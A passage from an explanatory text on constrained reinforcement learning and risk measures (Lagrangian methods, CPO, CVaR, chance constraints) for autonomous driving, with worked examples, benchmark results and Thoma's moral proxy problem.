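For each penalty λ, there is a best score the car could get if it ignored the limit. When λ is below 1,000, the car would always take route B and score 12 − 0.001λ, which falls as λ rises. When λ is above 1,000, it would always take route A and score 10 + 0.001λ, which rises with λ. The lowest of these best scores is 11, at λ = 1,000, and 11 is also the highest score the car can get within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between these two figures, which here is zero.

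The multiplier also measures how much more the car would earn if the limit were slightly looser. If the designer loosens the limit from 0.001 to 0.0011, the car can take route B on 55 percent of trips and earns 0.1 more, so the multiplier is 1,000 per extra expected crash. If the limit is looser than 0.002, it restricts nothing and the multiplier is zero.

Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the gap is zero under certain conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends the result to a broad class of learned policies and shows that it holds approximately for a sufficiently flexible neural network. Limits and prices are equivalent in the sense that both lead to the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost.

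Even when the duality gap is zero, training with the right penalty weights may not produce the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that could describe a patrol drone. The drone must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at its base, which it must pass through to travel between them. It can meet these requirements by tossing a coin at every choice.

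Suppose the drone earns a reward of 1 per minute at the base, and the designer sets the reward per minute at each site. If one site has a higher reward, the drone never visits the other. If both have the same reward but it is less than 1, the drone returns to base after every visit, so it spends half its time there and cannot spend a third at each site. If both rewards are more than 1, it stays at one site. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same score, including one that never leaves the first site. No fixed rewards will reliably teach the drone its job, but the two limits specify it exactly.

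The equivalence between a limit and a penalty can also fail when the designer is unsure how the world behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a worked counterexample that the duality gap can be greater than zero if the limit has to hold for every model in some range. The designer may then find no penalty for harm that has the same effect as the limit.

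### What an agent does with its allowance

A limit on expected harm still holds when the rewards change. If the reward for route B rises to 14, a car with a penalty of 1,000 per crash will take it on every trip, and crashes will double from 1 to 2 per 1,000 trips. A car with the limit will still take it on half its trips, which keeps crashes at 1 per 1,000. The penalty that matches the limit has risen to 2,000, but the designer doesn't need to know that to set the limit.

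The drawback of this stability is that the car may cause harm for very little reward. Suppose route B earns only 10.01. The best policy within the limit still takes it on half of all trips, because any extra reward counts and harm below the limit is not penalized. The car now causes one crash per 1,000 trips for an average gain of 0.005 per trip, and the multiplier has fallen to 5. Few people who set that limit would have meant the car to crash that often for so little. A designer can catch this by checking the multiplier after training, or avoid it by penalizing harm as well as limiting it. Geisslinger and colleagues' trajectory planner does both. It rejects paths above a maximum risk, then penalizes risk when it compares the rest.

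### A car that tosses a coin

The best policy for the two routes chooses between them at random. A limit often makes the best policy random, whereas in an ordinary MDP there is always a best policy that isn't. When the model is small and fully known, a computer can find the right mixture with a standard method called linear programming. In *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), the unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, as they were of q.

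*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, at least one optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness, which has one action for each situation. With a single limit, the car therefore needs to choose randomly in at most one situation, between two actions.

Even so, engineers may be reluctant to deploy such a policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, lists autonomous driving among the applications where it is hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. Engineers could use a recorded sequence of pseudorandom numbers to reproduce a decision later, but they would still have to justify it. After a crash on route B, the manufacturer would have to explain that the car took the more dangerous road because the fleet's limit allowed some extra risk.

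Ruling out randomness has drawbacks too. A car that must always make the same choice has to take route A every time, and earns 10 instead of 11. The same blog post also shows that checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of states grows.

### Raising the price until the limit holds

For a driving policy with too many states for linear programming, developers train a neural network by trial and error. The most common approach is the Lagrangian method, which treats the price as something else to learn. Each round has three steps:

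1. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the current price as the penalty for each crash.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise the price if that cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.

The new price is

λ_new = max{0, λ + α(J_C − d)}

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Take the two routes again, with α = 100,000 and a starting price of 50. The car takes route B at first, so its expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.001 and the price rises by 100. The price reaches 950 after nine rises, and all that time the car has been crashing at twice the permitted rate. At 1,050 it switches to route A, so the price falls back to 950 and the car returns to route B. From then on it alternates.

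On average over these later rounds, the car meets the limit exactly, but it doesn't follow the policy the designer wanted in any of them. If training stops after a round at 950, the finished car always takes route B. A neural network usually changes its behaviour more gradually, which makes the swings less severe, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. The method also never settles on the best policy in their patrol example.

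One remedy is to train a policy that takes the current penalty for breaking a limit as an extra input, so that the agent can keep adjusting the penalty after training. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the agent's long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one, and its reward comes as close to the best possible as the designer likes if the adjustments are small enough. This suits a patrol drone, which can measure its time at each site, but is much less suited to preventing crashes, because the penalty would rise only after somebody had been hit.

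### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy to stay near the limit during training, including the early ones. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a new price from scratch at each update. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes to the policy would affect each total.
3. Consider only policies close to the current one, and among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
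4. If no nearby policy is within the limit, ignore reward and take the step that lowers the cost fastest.

"Close" means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their actions, is at most δ. The predictions are reliable only for small changes, and this is what makes a guarantee possible. After an exact update,

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

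Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state.

The second term is the possible excess over the limit, and it can be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400 times ε. If the new policy changes the expected number of crashes by 0.001 in some state, the bound allows up to 1.4 expected crashes above a limit of 0.001. Reducing the excess to a tenth of the limit with the same ε would require a δ of about 0.00000000005, and the policy would barely change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that steps small enough to guarantee the limit are too small to be practical.

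In practice, CPO did far better than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it in the simplest tasks. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but overshot or overcorrected before then. Starting it with a penalty weight of 1,000 in the simplest tasks kept costs down, but the robots sometimes earned much less reward.

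| | During training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | No limit on how far a policy may exceed d | Meets d if the training converges |
| Lagrangian method with a price that keeps changing in use | The same | The long-run average meets d |
| CPO | Each exact update exceeds d by no more than the bound | The same bound applies to the last policy |

In practice, CPO estimates the costs from samples and solves each update only approximately, so it can still make a bad update. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The guarantees also apply only to the environment in which the costs arise, so training in a simulator gives a guarantee only about simulated crashes.

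### Two driving studies

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained cars in SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react. The cars had to overtake on a two-lane highway and turn left at an intersection and a T-junction, both without traffic lights. A car earned 1 point per metre and 30 for reaching its goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the trip. The limit was an expected cost of 0.01 per trip, or one such event per 1,000 trips, the same limit as in the two-route example.

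Li and colleagues compared their method, COX-Q, with four others. All five adjust a penalty for harm, as the Lagrangian method does. CPPOPID learns only from trips made with the newest policy, while the other four also reuse older data. The table gives collisions in 2,000 test trips, with all unsafe events in brackets.

| | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 331 (430) | 183 (214) | 195 (289) |
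| SACLag | 194 (196) | 33 (53) | 55 (81) |
| CAL | 186 (193) | 23 (24) | 36 (36) |
| TQC-ORAC | 97 (100) | 18 (19) | 28 (33) |
| COX-Q | 99 (103) | 12 (14) | 21 (21) |
| Number allowed by the limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No method came near the limit. The best result was COX-Q's at the intersection, where its cost was seven times the limit. In overtaking, its cost was more than fifty times the limit. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a limit close to zero to push the cost as low as possible, so they did not expect to meet it during training. Overtaking was unusually hard because the simulated cars changed lanes instantly and without signalling. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

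TQC-ORAC had the fewest collisions when overtaking, but the car ran out of time before reaching the goal in 887 of its 2,000 trips, compared with none for COX-Q. A car can satisfy a limit on crashes by hardly driving, so the limit is only informative alongside a measure of how often the car completes its trip.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) trained and tested five constrained methods, including CPO, on recorded traffic instead of invented scenarios. The scenes came from two collections, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, and ran in the MetaDrive simulator. A crash or leaving the road had a cost of 2. The methods were trained on 5,000 scenes from each collection and tested on another 1,000.

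The methods' average cost per scene ranged from 1.15 to 2.61 on Waymo and from 1.56 to 3.26 on nuPlan. Replaying the original human driving gave averages of 0.16 and 0.07. The human drivers presumably crashed in very few of these scenes, so part of the measured cost is probably an artefact of the simulation, but the gap between the methods and the human driving is still wide. The method with the lowest average cost on the Waymo scenes reached its destination in only 67 percent of them.

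Keswani and Bhattacharyya then gave each policy an extra input, a learned forecast of how many steps remained before the next crash or road exit. This lowered the average cost for four of the five methods on the Waymo scenes. On nuPlan, it lowered the average cost for three methods and more than doubled it for the other two.

The paper doesn't state the limit it used or give a separate collision rate, so a reader can't tell whether any policy met its limit. The results do show that a cost measured under some conditions may be a poor guide to the cost under others. One method's average cost on the Waymo scenes was 2.61 after training on them and 7.61 after training on nuPlan. A little noise in the simulated lidar raised CPO's average cost from about 2 to more than 10, but the cost stayed below 3 when the forecast was added.

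### From simulated contacts to injuries

Both studies measure cost by counting events, regardless of severity, but a pedestrian's chance of serious injury rises steeply with the car's speed. Two policies with the same number of collisions could therefore injure very different numbers of people.

A designer could assign higher costs to worse events, but this can backfire. When Li and colleagues set a lower cost for breaking traffic rules than for colliding, their car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions. They returned to a single cost of 10 for every event. Adding a cost for risky situations, such as a short time to collision, sped up learning at first but gave worse final results. By contrast, Lu and colleagues at Waymo reduced failures with a graded penalty for getting too close. Their policy was also learning from human driving, which may explain the difference.

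A limit per trip is also hard to convert into a rate per kilometre. Suppose each simulated trip in SMARTS covers 300 metres. A car that met the limit would then have one unsafe event every 300 km, while the drunk teenage driver in Knox and colleagues' comparison travels about 2,000 km per collision. This comparison is unfair to the car, since every simulated trip contains a difficult manoeuvre and most real kilometres do not. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a real car meets each kind of manoeuvre, how faithfully the simulator reproduces it, and how many contacts injure someone. Neither study provides those figures, yet laws and safety targets concern injuries and deaths on real roads.

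Discounting distorts the count further. With γ = 0.99, a crash 300 steps into a trip has only 5 percent of its full weight. A policy that crashes at that point on 2 percent of its trips has an expected discounted cost of just under 0.001, so it satisfies a limit of 0.001, which appears to allow only one crash in 1,000 trips.

### Too few crashes to learn from

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty for a crash using the measured crash rate, which becomes harder to estimate as the driving improves and crashes become rarer. Suppose it measures the rate over batches of 100 trips while the car always takes route B. About 82 percent of batches will contain no crash, and after each of these the penalty will fall by 100, even though the car's true crash rate is twice the limit. After a batch with one crash, the penalty will rise by 900. These changes are right on average, but they make the penalty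 swing widely. Larger batches would steady it, but each update would then require many more trips.

A neural network can estimate the cost of situations it has rarely met, but its estimates tend to be too low. Training favours actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to pick out those whose cost the network has underestimated. In tests with simulated robots avoiding obstacles, Li and colleagues found that the networks underestimated the cost early in training, which led the robots to exceed the limit. They concluded that, with costs this rare, the bias mattered more than how the robots explored. Their remedies include training several networks and basing decisions on the worse part of the predicted range, an idea related to conditional value at risk (CVaR).

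Researchers using other methods describe the same problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, say that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations because the agent runs out of examples to learn from as violations become rare. They instead limit predicted risk, which they calculate from a forecast of the cost and the forecast's uncertainty. This gives the agent a signal at every step, but an inaccurate forecast makes the limit inaccurate too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, also report weak safety signals near the limit, and add a separate component that corrects unsafe actions while the car is driving.

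More training would give an agent more crashes to learn from, but this is only acceptable in a simulator. COX-Q caused between 1,123 and 1,794 unsafe events in each scenario while gathering its training data, and CPPOPID caused as many as 5,513. A limit on harm during training matters most for agents that learn in the real world, and these figures are far too high for a car to learn there.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

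A limit on expected harm restricts only the average, so it allows a few trips to be very dangerous. For example, a limit of one expected crash per 1,000 trips is met if every trip has a 0.001 chance of a crash, or if 999 trips are perfectly safe and one is certain to end in a crash.

Maximising reward can cause this concentration. Suppose half of all trips are in a district with only safe roads, and the other half are in a district with routes A and B. The average risk stays at 0.001 even if every car in the second district takes route B, so the policy that maximises reward now sends them all that way. People who live along route B, the riskier route, face twice as much traffic as before because the roads in another district are safe. Beckers and colleagues' penalty for overburdened groups is meant to discourage this kind of unfairness.

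The plan also looks wrong when the second district is considered alone. If the designer solved the problem again for that district, with the same limit, the best policy would take route B only half the time. Bellman's method of working backwards relies on the principle that the rest of a best plan is still best from any point the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this principle can fail when the limit applies to expected frequencies, but holds when it applies to each individual path. Under a path limit, a car that always drives in the second district must keep its own long-run record within 0.001, however safe the other cars are.

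A stricter alternative is to limit the risk at every decision. If no choice may carry a crash risk above 0.001, the car can never take route B, which has a risk of 0.002. Tossing a coin to pick the route doesn't help, because the car still faces the full 0.002 risk whenever the coin lands on route B. The car earns 10 per trip instead of 11 and, in this example, has no crashes.

Even if the risk at each step is limited, the total can still be large. A car that makes 100 decisions on a trip, each with a 0.1 percent risk of a crash, has a 9.5 percent chance of crashing. To keep the risk for the whole trip within 0.1 percent, the limit on each decision would have to be about 0.001 percent, and risks that small are much harder to estimate. A tight limit may also leave the car with no permitted action, for example when another driver has already pulled out in front of it.

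Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, apply a limit at every step to highway driving. They avoid estimating a tiny probability by using a safety index based on the distance to other vehicles and how fast the gap is closing. In simplified form, the index is

φ = minimum gap − actual gap + k × closing speed

and a positive value means danger. With a minimum gap of 10 metres and k = 2 seconds, a car 30 metres behind a lorry has an index of −10 if it is closing at 5 metres per second, and +4 if it is closing at 12. If the index is positive, the next action must lower it. If the index is zero or below, the next action must keep it there.

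A single multiplier can't enforce a separate limit in every state, so Fischer and colleagues train a second network to set the multiplier according to the situation. The multiplier should be zero where the car is safely within the limit and positive where it is right at the limit. It grows without bound where no action can satisfy the limit, and the software treats any value above a threshold as infinite. A value that high therefore also signals that the policy has learned no safe way out of the situation. But the network learns the multiplier from experience, so the multiplier is least reliable in the rare situations where a warning matters most.

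## Giving extra weight to rare disasters

A penalty for harm and a limit on expected harm both use averages, so a 0.001 chance of a penalty of 500 counts the same as a certain penalty of 0.5. Whoever is accountable for a disaster may want it to count for more. Several risk measures, many borrowed from finance, can give it that extra weight, and the choice of measure can change which action a car takes.

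### One choice under five measures

Suppose a car detects something indistinct at the roadside. Slowing down always costs 1. Keeping speed usually costs nothing, but once in 1,000 times the object moves into the road and the crash costs 500. A risk measure turns each option's possible costs into a single number, and the car takes the option with the lower number. In these definitions, Z is the uncertain cost and α is a probability the designer chooses.

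- Expected cost is the average used so far, E[Z].
- Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest z for which P(Z > z) is at most α. With α = 0.01, it is the 99th percentile of the cost.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.
- Entropic risk is (1/θ) · ln E[e^(θZ)]. The exponential makes large costs count for much more than small ones, and a higher θ means more caution.
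- Worst-case cost is the highest cost that can occur, however unlikely it is.

With α = 0.01 and θ = 0.01, the results are:

| Measure | Slow down | Keep speed | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 0.5 | Keep speed |
| VaR | 1 | 0 | Keep speed |
| CVaR | 1 | 50 | Slow down |
| Entropic risk | 1 | 13.8 | Slow down |
| Worst-case cost | 1 | 500 | Slow down |

The VaR for keeping speed is 0 because crashes happen less than 1 percent of the time, which puts them beyond the 99th percentile. CVaR includes crashes because it averages the worst 1 percent of outcomes. A tenth of those outcomes are crashes with a cost of 500, and the rest have a cost of 0, so CVaR is 0.1 × 500 = 50.

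This calculation must count only enough of the zero-cost outcomes to fill the worst 1 percent. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. A common shortcut, averaging all costs above the VaR, would give 500 here.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, P(Z > z) ≤ α, and is equivalent to requiring that VaR be no higher than z. The car may keep its speed if the designer allows a cost above 2 at most 1 percent of the time, but must slow down if the limit is 0.05 percent. Neither answer would change if the crash cost 500 million. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, therefore consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not for costs that vary in severity. In one of their examples, a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20 percent chance of a cost of ten billion to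 reduce a more ordinary cost from 2 to 1.99.

Worst-case planning has the opposite fault of being too cautious. Nearly every manoeuvre could end in a crash, so a car programmed only to avoid the worst outcome would stay parked.

CVaR ranges from the average to the worst case. In this example, the CVaR of keeping speed is 0.5/α, which rises from 0.5 when α is 1 to 500 when α is 0.001. The car should slow down at any α below 0.5. With entropic risk, it should slow down once θ exceeds about 0.0025, but few designers would have an intuition for that number.

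### Tests for a risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. They propose six rules that the size of the deposit should follow, and show that several popular measures of risk break them.

A controller whose costs are never higher than another's should not get a higher risk score. Adding the variance to the average cost, a common way to penalise uncertainty, breaks this rule. Suppose one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The first is never worse, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, because the first controller's costs are more spread out.

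Another rule is that changing the units of the costs should only change the units of the deposit. Entropic risk breaks this rule. With θ = 0.001 and costs in dollars, keeping speed has a risk of 0.65 and slowing down has a risk of 1, so the car keeps its speed. If an engineer enters the same costs in cents without changing θ, the risks become about 43,000 and 100, and the car slows down.

The deposit required for two robots together should also be no larger than the sum of their separate deposits. VaR can violate this rule. Suppose each of two drones has an independent 0.6 percent chance of a crash that costs 500. At the 99th percentile, each drone's VaR is 0. The chance that at least one crashes is about 1.2 percent, so their combined VaR is 500. An operator could therefore make the risk appear to be zero by assessing each drone separately.

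The other three rules are that adding a guaranteed cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount, that the deposit depends only on the probabilities of the costs, and that combining costs that always rise and fall together doesn't reduce the total deposit. Expected cost, CVaR and worst-case cost satisfy all six rules, and every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. Majumdar and Pavone admit that the rules about combining risks make less sense for low-level control, where a robot can't perform one part of a movement without the other.

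### Calculating CVaR from simulated futures

CVaR seems to require finding the 99th percentile before averaging the costs beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this:

CVaR = min over w of [ w + (1/α) · E[max(0, Z − w)] ]

Here w is a trial threshold. The formula adds w to 1/α times the average excess above w. Raising w slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by about that amount times P(Z > w)/α. If costs are smoothly spread, these changes balance when a fraction α of outcomes lies above w, so the best threshold is the VaR.

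For keeping speed, w = 0 gives 0 + 100 × 0.001 × 500 = 50, w = 10 gives 10 + 100 × 0.001 × 490 = 59, and w = −1 gives 149. The minimum is 50, as before. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 proof assumes that the probability distribution of costs has no jumps, which isn't true when a car either crashes or doesn't. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to cases like this, including models built from a finite number of scenarios.

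The formula is useful because a computer can search for the best manoeuvre and the best threshold at the same time. It can also replace the expectation with an average over simulated futures. If the planner simulates q futures with costs Z₁ to Z_q, it minimises

w + (1/(qα)) · Σ max(0, Z_k − w)

The estimate can be very poor if q is small. With 100 simulated futures, there is a 90 percent chance that none contains the crash, in which case the estimated CVaR of keeping speed is 0. If one future contains it, the estimate is 500. With 1,000 futures, the estimate is 50 for each crash that appears, but there is still a 37 percent chance that none contains a crash. Reducing the typical error to 10 percent takes about 100,000 futures, which is a lot for a car that has to compare dozens of manoeuvres several times a second.

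The problem is milder when costs vary smoothly, but it remains. All 1,000 futures then help estimate the average, while only the worst ten determine the CVaR at 1 percent. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) derive an accuracy guarantee that needs a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/α², where α is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged. Moving from the worst 10 percent to the worst 1 percent therefore takes about 100 times as many samples for the same guarantee.

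### Risk at each step and over a whole trip

A car makes many decisions on a trip, and the designer has to choose whether to apply the risk measure to each decision or to the whole trip. Suppose the car keeps its speed past 100 indistinct objects, and that a crash ends the trip. As in the earlier example of 100 risky decisions, about 9.5 percent of trips end in a crash. The worst 1 percent of trips therefore all end in a crash, and the CVaR of the whole trip is 500. Adding up a CVaR of 50 for every decision gives 5,000, ten times the most that the trip can cost.

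Applying CVaR to a trip's total cost can make a machine reverse its preferences partway through. Suppose a drone ranks each route by the average cost of the worst half of its outcomes. A long route always costs 11. The cost of the direct route depends on the wind, which will be known soon after take-off.

| Wind | Probability | Cost of the direct route | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
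| Steady | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Gusty | 0.5 | 20 one time in four, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| Not yet known | | | 12.5 |

Before take-off, the drone chooses the long route because its cost rating of 11 is lower than the direct route's 12.5. But whichever wind the drone meets, it will then rate the direct route at 10, which is better than the long route. The rating changes because the worst half of all outcomes, taken before the wind is known, contains every outcome that costs 20 and is filled out with steady-wind outcomes that cost 10. This is different from combining the worst half of the outcomes for each kind of wind.

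Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example, in which a robot rejects a plan at the start although it would accept that plan in every situation that could follow. They recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backward from the last step, as in Bellman's method. The drone first rates the direct route at 10 in either wind, then averages the worst half of those ratings, which also gives 10. It therefore chooses the direct route and has no reason to switch later.

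This nested CVaR can be extremely cautious. Suppose a trip has a 1 percent chance of fog and, in fog, a 1 percent chance of a crash costing 500. The crash has a probability of 0.0001, so the CVaR of the whole trip at 1 percent is 5. The nested version first takes the worst 1 percent of outcomes in fog, which is the crash, and then the worst 1 percent of weather, which is the fog, so the risk is 500. This is the worst case, although the designer asked only for the worst 1 percent. Majumdar and Pavone concede that nested measures are harder to interpret.

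Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR to the car's uncertainty about its current situation. In the cyclist example, the car braked hard if the chance that the cyclist was riding on exceeded 5 percent. If the car instead considers only the worst 10 percent of the situations it may be in, it multiplies its estimate of that chance by up to ten, so it should brake hard once the original estimate exceeds 0.5 percent. It will avoid more collisions but make many more needless stops.

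Pariente and Indelman's planner still averages over what may happen later. If there is a 0.001 chance of unavoidable ice around the next bend, and the car will recognise the ice as soon as it gets there, the car is never uncertain about its current state, so the planner weights the ice only by its probability. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that their measure may understate the risk of a whole trip when costs at different steps are strongly linked.

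### Chance and ignorance

All these calculations took the 0.001 probability as given. The CVaR is 50 whether that probability comes from a million similar encounters or is a network's guess about an object unlike anything in its training data. More data would improve the guess but would not remove the chance that an object moves into the road.

CVaR does give some protection against a wrong probability. It equals the highest expected cost over every set of probabilities in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the model assumes. At α = 0.01, a crash with an estimated probability of 0.001 could be up to 100 times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.1, and 0.1 × 500 is again 50. Majumdar and Pavone show that every measure meeting their first four rules is also the highest expected cost over some set of probabilities.

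That protection fails if the danger is missing from the model's training data and the model gives it a probability of zero, since 100 times zero is zero. To make the car careful in unfamiliar situations, designers therefore need a separate measure of the model's uncertainty. One option is to train several models and compare their predictions. If three models put the probability of a crash at 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.004, the expected cost of keeping speed is 0.1, 0.5 or 2. A car that acts on the highest estimate slows down, and engineers can use the disagreement to decide where to collect more data. However, models trained on the same recordings may all lack the same examples and so agree on a wrong prediction.

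### Recent planners

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, add a risk measure to DrivoR, an existing driving system that uses only cameras. The system proposes 64 trajectories, and a network imagines how each would turn out under four possible futures. It then predicts ten quantiles, or percentile points, of each trajectory's long-term score, where a higher score is better. The final ranking is

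average − 0.5 × (average − mean of the worst 20 percent) − 0.1 × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation across the four futures. On NAVSIM-v1, a test built from recorded traffic that does not react to the car, the score rose from 93.1 to 94.2, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. On HUGSIM, where the car's actions affect what it sees next, the score rose from 35.7 to 39.5.

Risk aversion accounted for little of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues added the parts one at a time, risk-sensitive ranking contributed the last 0.3 points on NAVSIM-v1 and the last 0.7 on a harder version of the test. Most of the rest came from predicting the consequences of each trajectory. Focusing on the worst 20 percent of outcomes can also miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster. If the ten quantiles are evenly spaced, all of them would be harmless outcomes for keeping speed past the roadside object,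 and the planner would calculate no risk.

Pariente and Indelman added their measure, based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), to two existing planners without redesigning them, since it changes only the cost calculation. They ran each planner 500 times in each of four simulated tasks. The planners represented their uncertainty with 200 possible states and considered the worst 10 percent. In a pursuit task, entering a danger zone carried a 90 percent chance of a reward of 10 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 90, for an average of zero. One standard planner spent an average of 4.03 steps per run in the zones, compared with 0.04 for the same planner with CVaR.

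In a task where the robot had to push an object past an obstacle, using CVaR with that planner cut collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but it also cut the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal from 64 to 33 percent. A nested CVaR planner had 2.18 collisions per run and reached the goal in 71 percent of runs. Pariente and Indelman attribute the drop in goals reached to the choice of 10 percent, and expect the robot to miss fewer goals with a larger fraction.

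CVaR can also be used in a safety filter. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses one based on a barrier function, which measures how far the car is from an unsafe state. The filter pairs ten possible positions of the car with ten possible positions of a pedestrian, and limits the average shortfall in safety over the worst 5 percent of the 100 pairs. A relaxed version may exceed the limit slightly, at a penalty, when no action would satisfy it. Because the filter takes time to compute and makes the car swerve widely, a monitor turns it on only after the safety margin has been too small on recent steps.

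The hardest simulations had three pedestrians, with each position uncertain by up to 5 metres in each direction:

| Filter | Runs without coming too close | Average closest distance | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 67% | 6.3 m | 22 ms |
| CVaR at every step | 98% | 11.3 m | 56 ms |
| Relaxed CVaR at every step | 97% | 12 m | 75 ms |
| CVaR when the monitor calls for it | 94–96% | 7.1–8.3 m | 24–26 ms |

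Switching keeps most of the safety at less than half the computing time. But the worst 5 percent contains only five pairs, drawn from ten pedestrian positions, so the filter has little information about rare errors. A failure in 4 to 6 percent of encounters would be intolerable on a road, though the position errors in this test were very large.

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) create rare dangers during training. They take a network that predicts ordinary traffic and retrain it so that one or two nearby vehicles drive in ways meant to make the car fail. They then freeze this attacker and train the car's planner against it. The planner is trained to reduce regret, which is how much worse it does than the original planner under the same attack. This keeps training from focusing on attacks that no planner could survive. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives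 extra weight to whichever attack, by one vehicle or two, causes more regret.

On a set of difficult scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, the score rose from 77.45 to 80.05. Without CVaR it was 77.40, so in this test the gain came from the extra weight on the worst attacks. The attacker can also find situations missing from the recordings, which fills some gaps in the planner's knowledge. But the probabilities in the calculation measure how often the attacker uses two vehicles, not how often such events happen on real roads. Nie and colleagues also say their method does not cover every scenario or guarantee safety.

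### Caution for one car or for the whole fleet

A car that minimises CVaR at 1 percent for each choice slows down for every indistinct object. Over a million such choices, the total cost of slowing down is exactly 1,000,000. The total cost of keeping speed is about 500,000 if the crashes are independent, because there will be close to 1,000 of them. The CVaR of that total, which is the average of the worst 1 percent of possible totals, is about 542,000. Minimising CVaR for the whole fleet therefore favours keeping speed.

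In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf a machine makes such choices. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine may stand in for an individual, such as its owner or the driver it replaces, or for someone who controls many machines, such as the manufacturer or a regulator.

In Thoma's main driving example, a car approaches a person who is stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. Changing lanes has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes. Thoma expects that many people would stay in lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a manufacturer settles 100,000 independent cases like this at once, staying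 in lane leads to about 300 deaths. Changing lanes leads to about 200, and the chance that it leads to more than 250 is only 0.7 percent. Staying in lane therefore looks unreasonable from the manufacturer's position.

Designing these machines to minimise expected cost, as is usual, therefore implicitly takes the manufacturer's side. Thoma sees reasons to take the individual's side instead. Reasonable people differ about risk, and a state or company that respects this might let owners choose how their cars handle it. Owners may also feel responsible for what their cars do, and it seems unfair to burden them with a decision they would have rejected. However, a design that takes the individual's side will almost certainly kill more people.

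Taking the manufacturer's side avoids those deaths and matches the facts, since designers are deciding many cases at once. It also gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma doesn't settle the question, but she argues that designers can't avoid it by saying everyone shares responsibility, because the two positions call for different software.

The individual's case for staying in lane looks weaker if the individual could be a victim. If the victims are random road users, each person's chance of being killed is a third lower when every car changes lanes. Staying in lane makes a crash that kills two people less likely, which matters to whoever would have to live with having caused it, but it doesn't make anyone's journey safer. This argument fails if the two choices put different groups at risk, which raises the question of how to share risk fairly.

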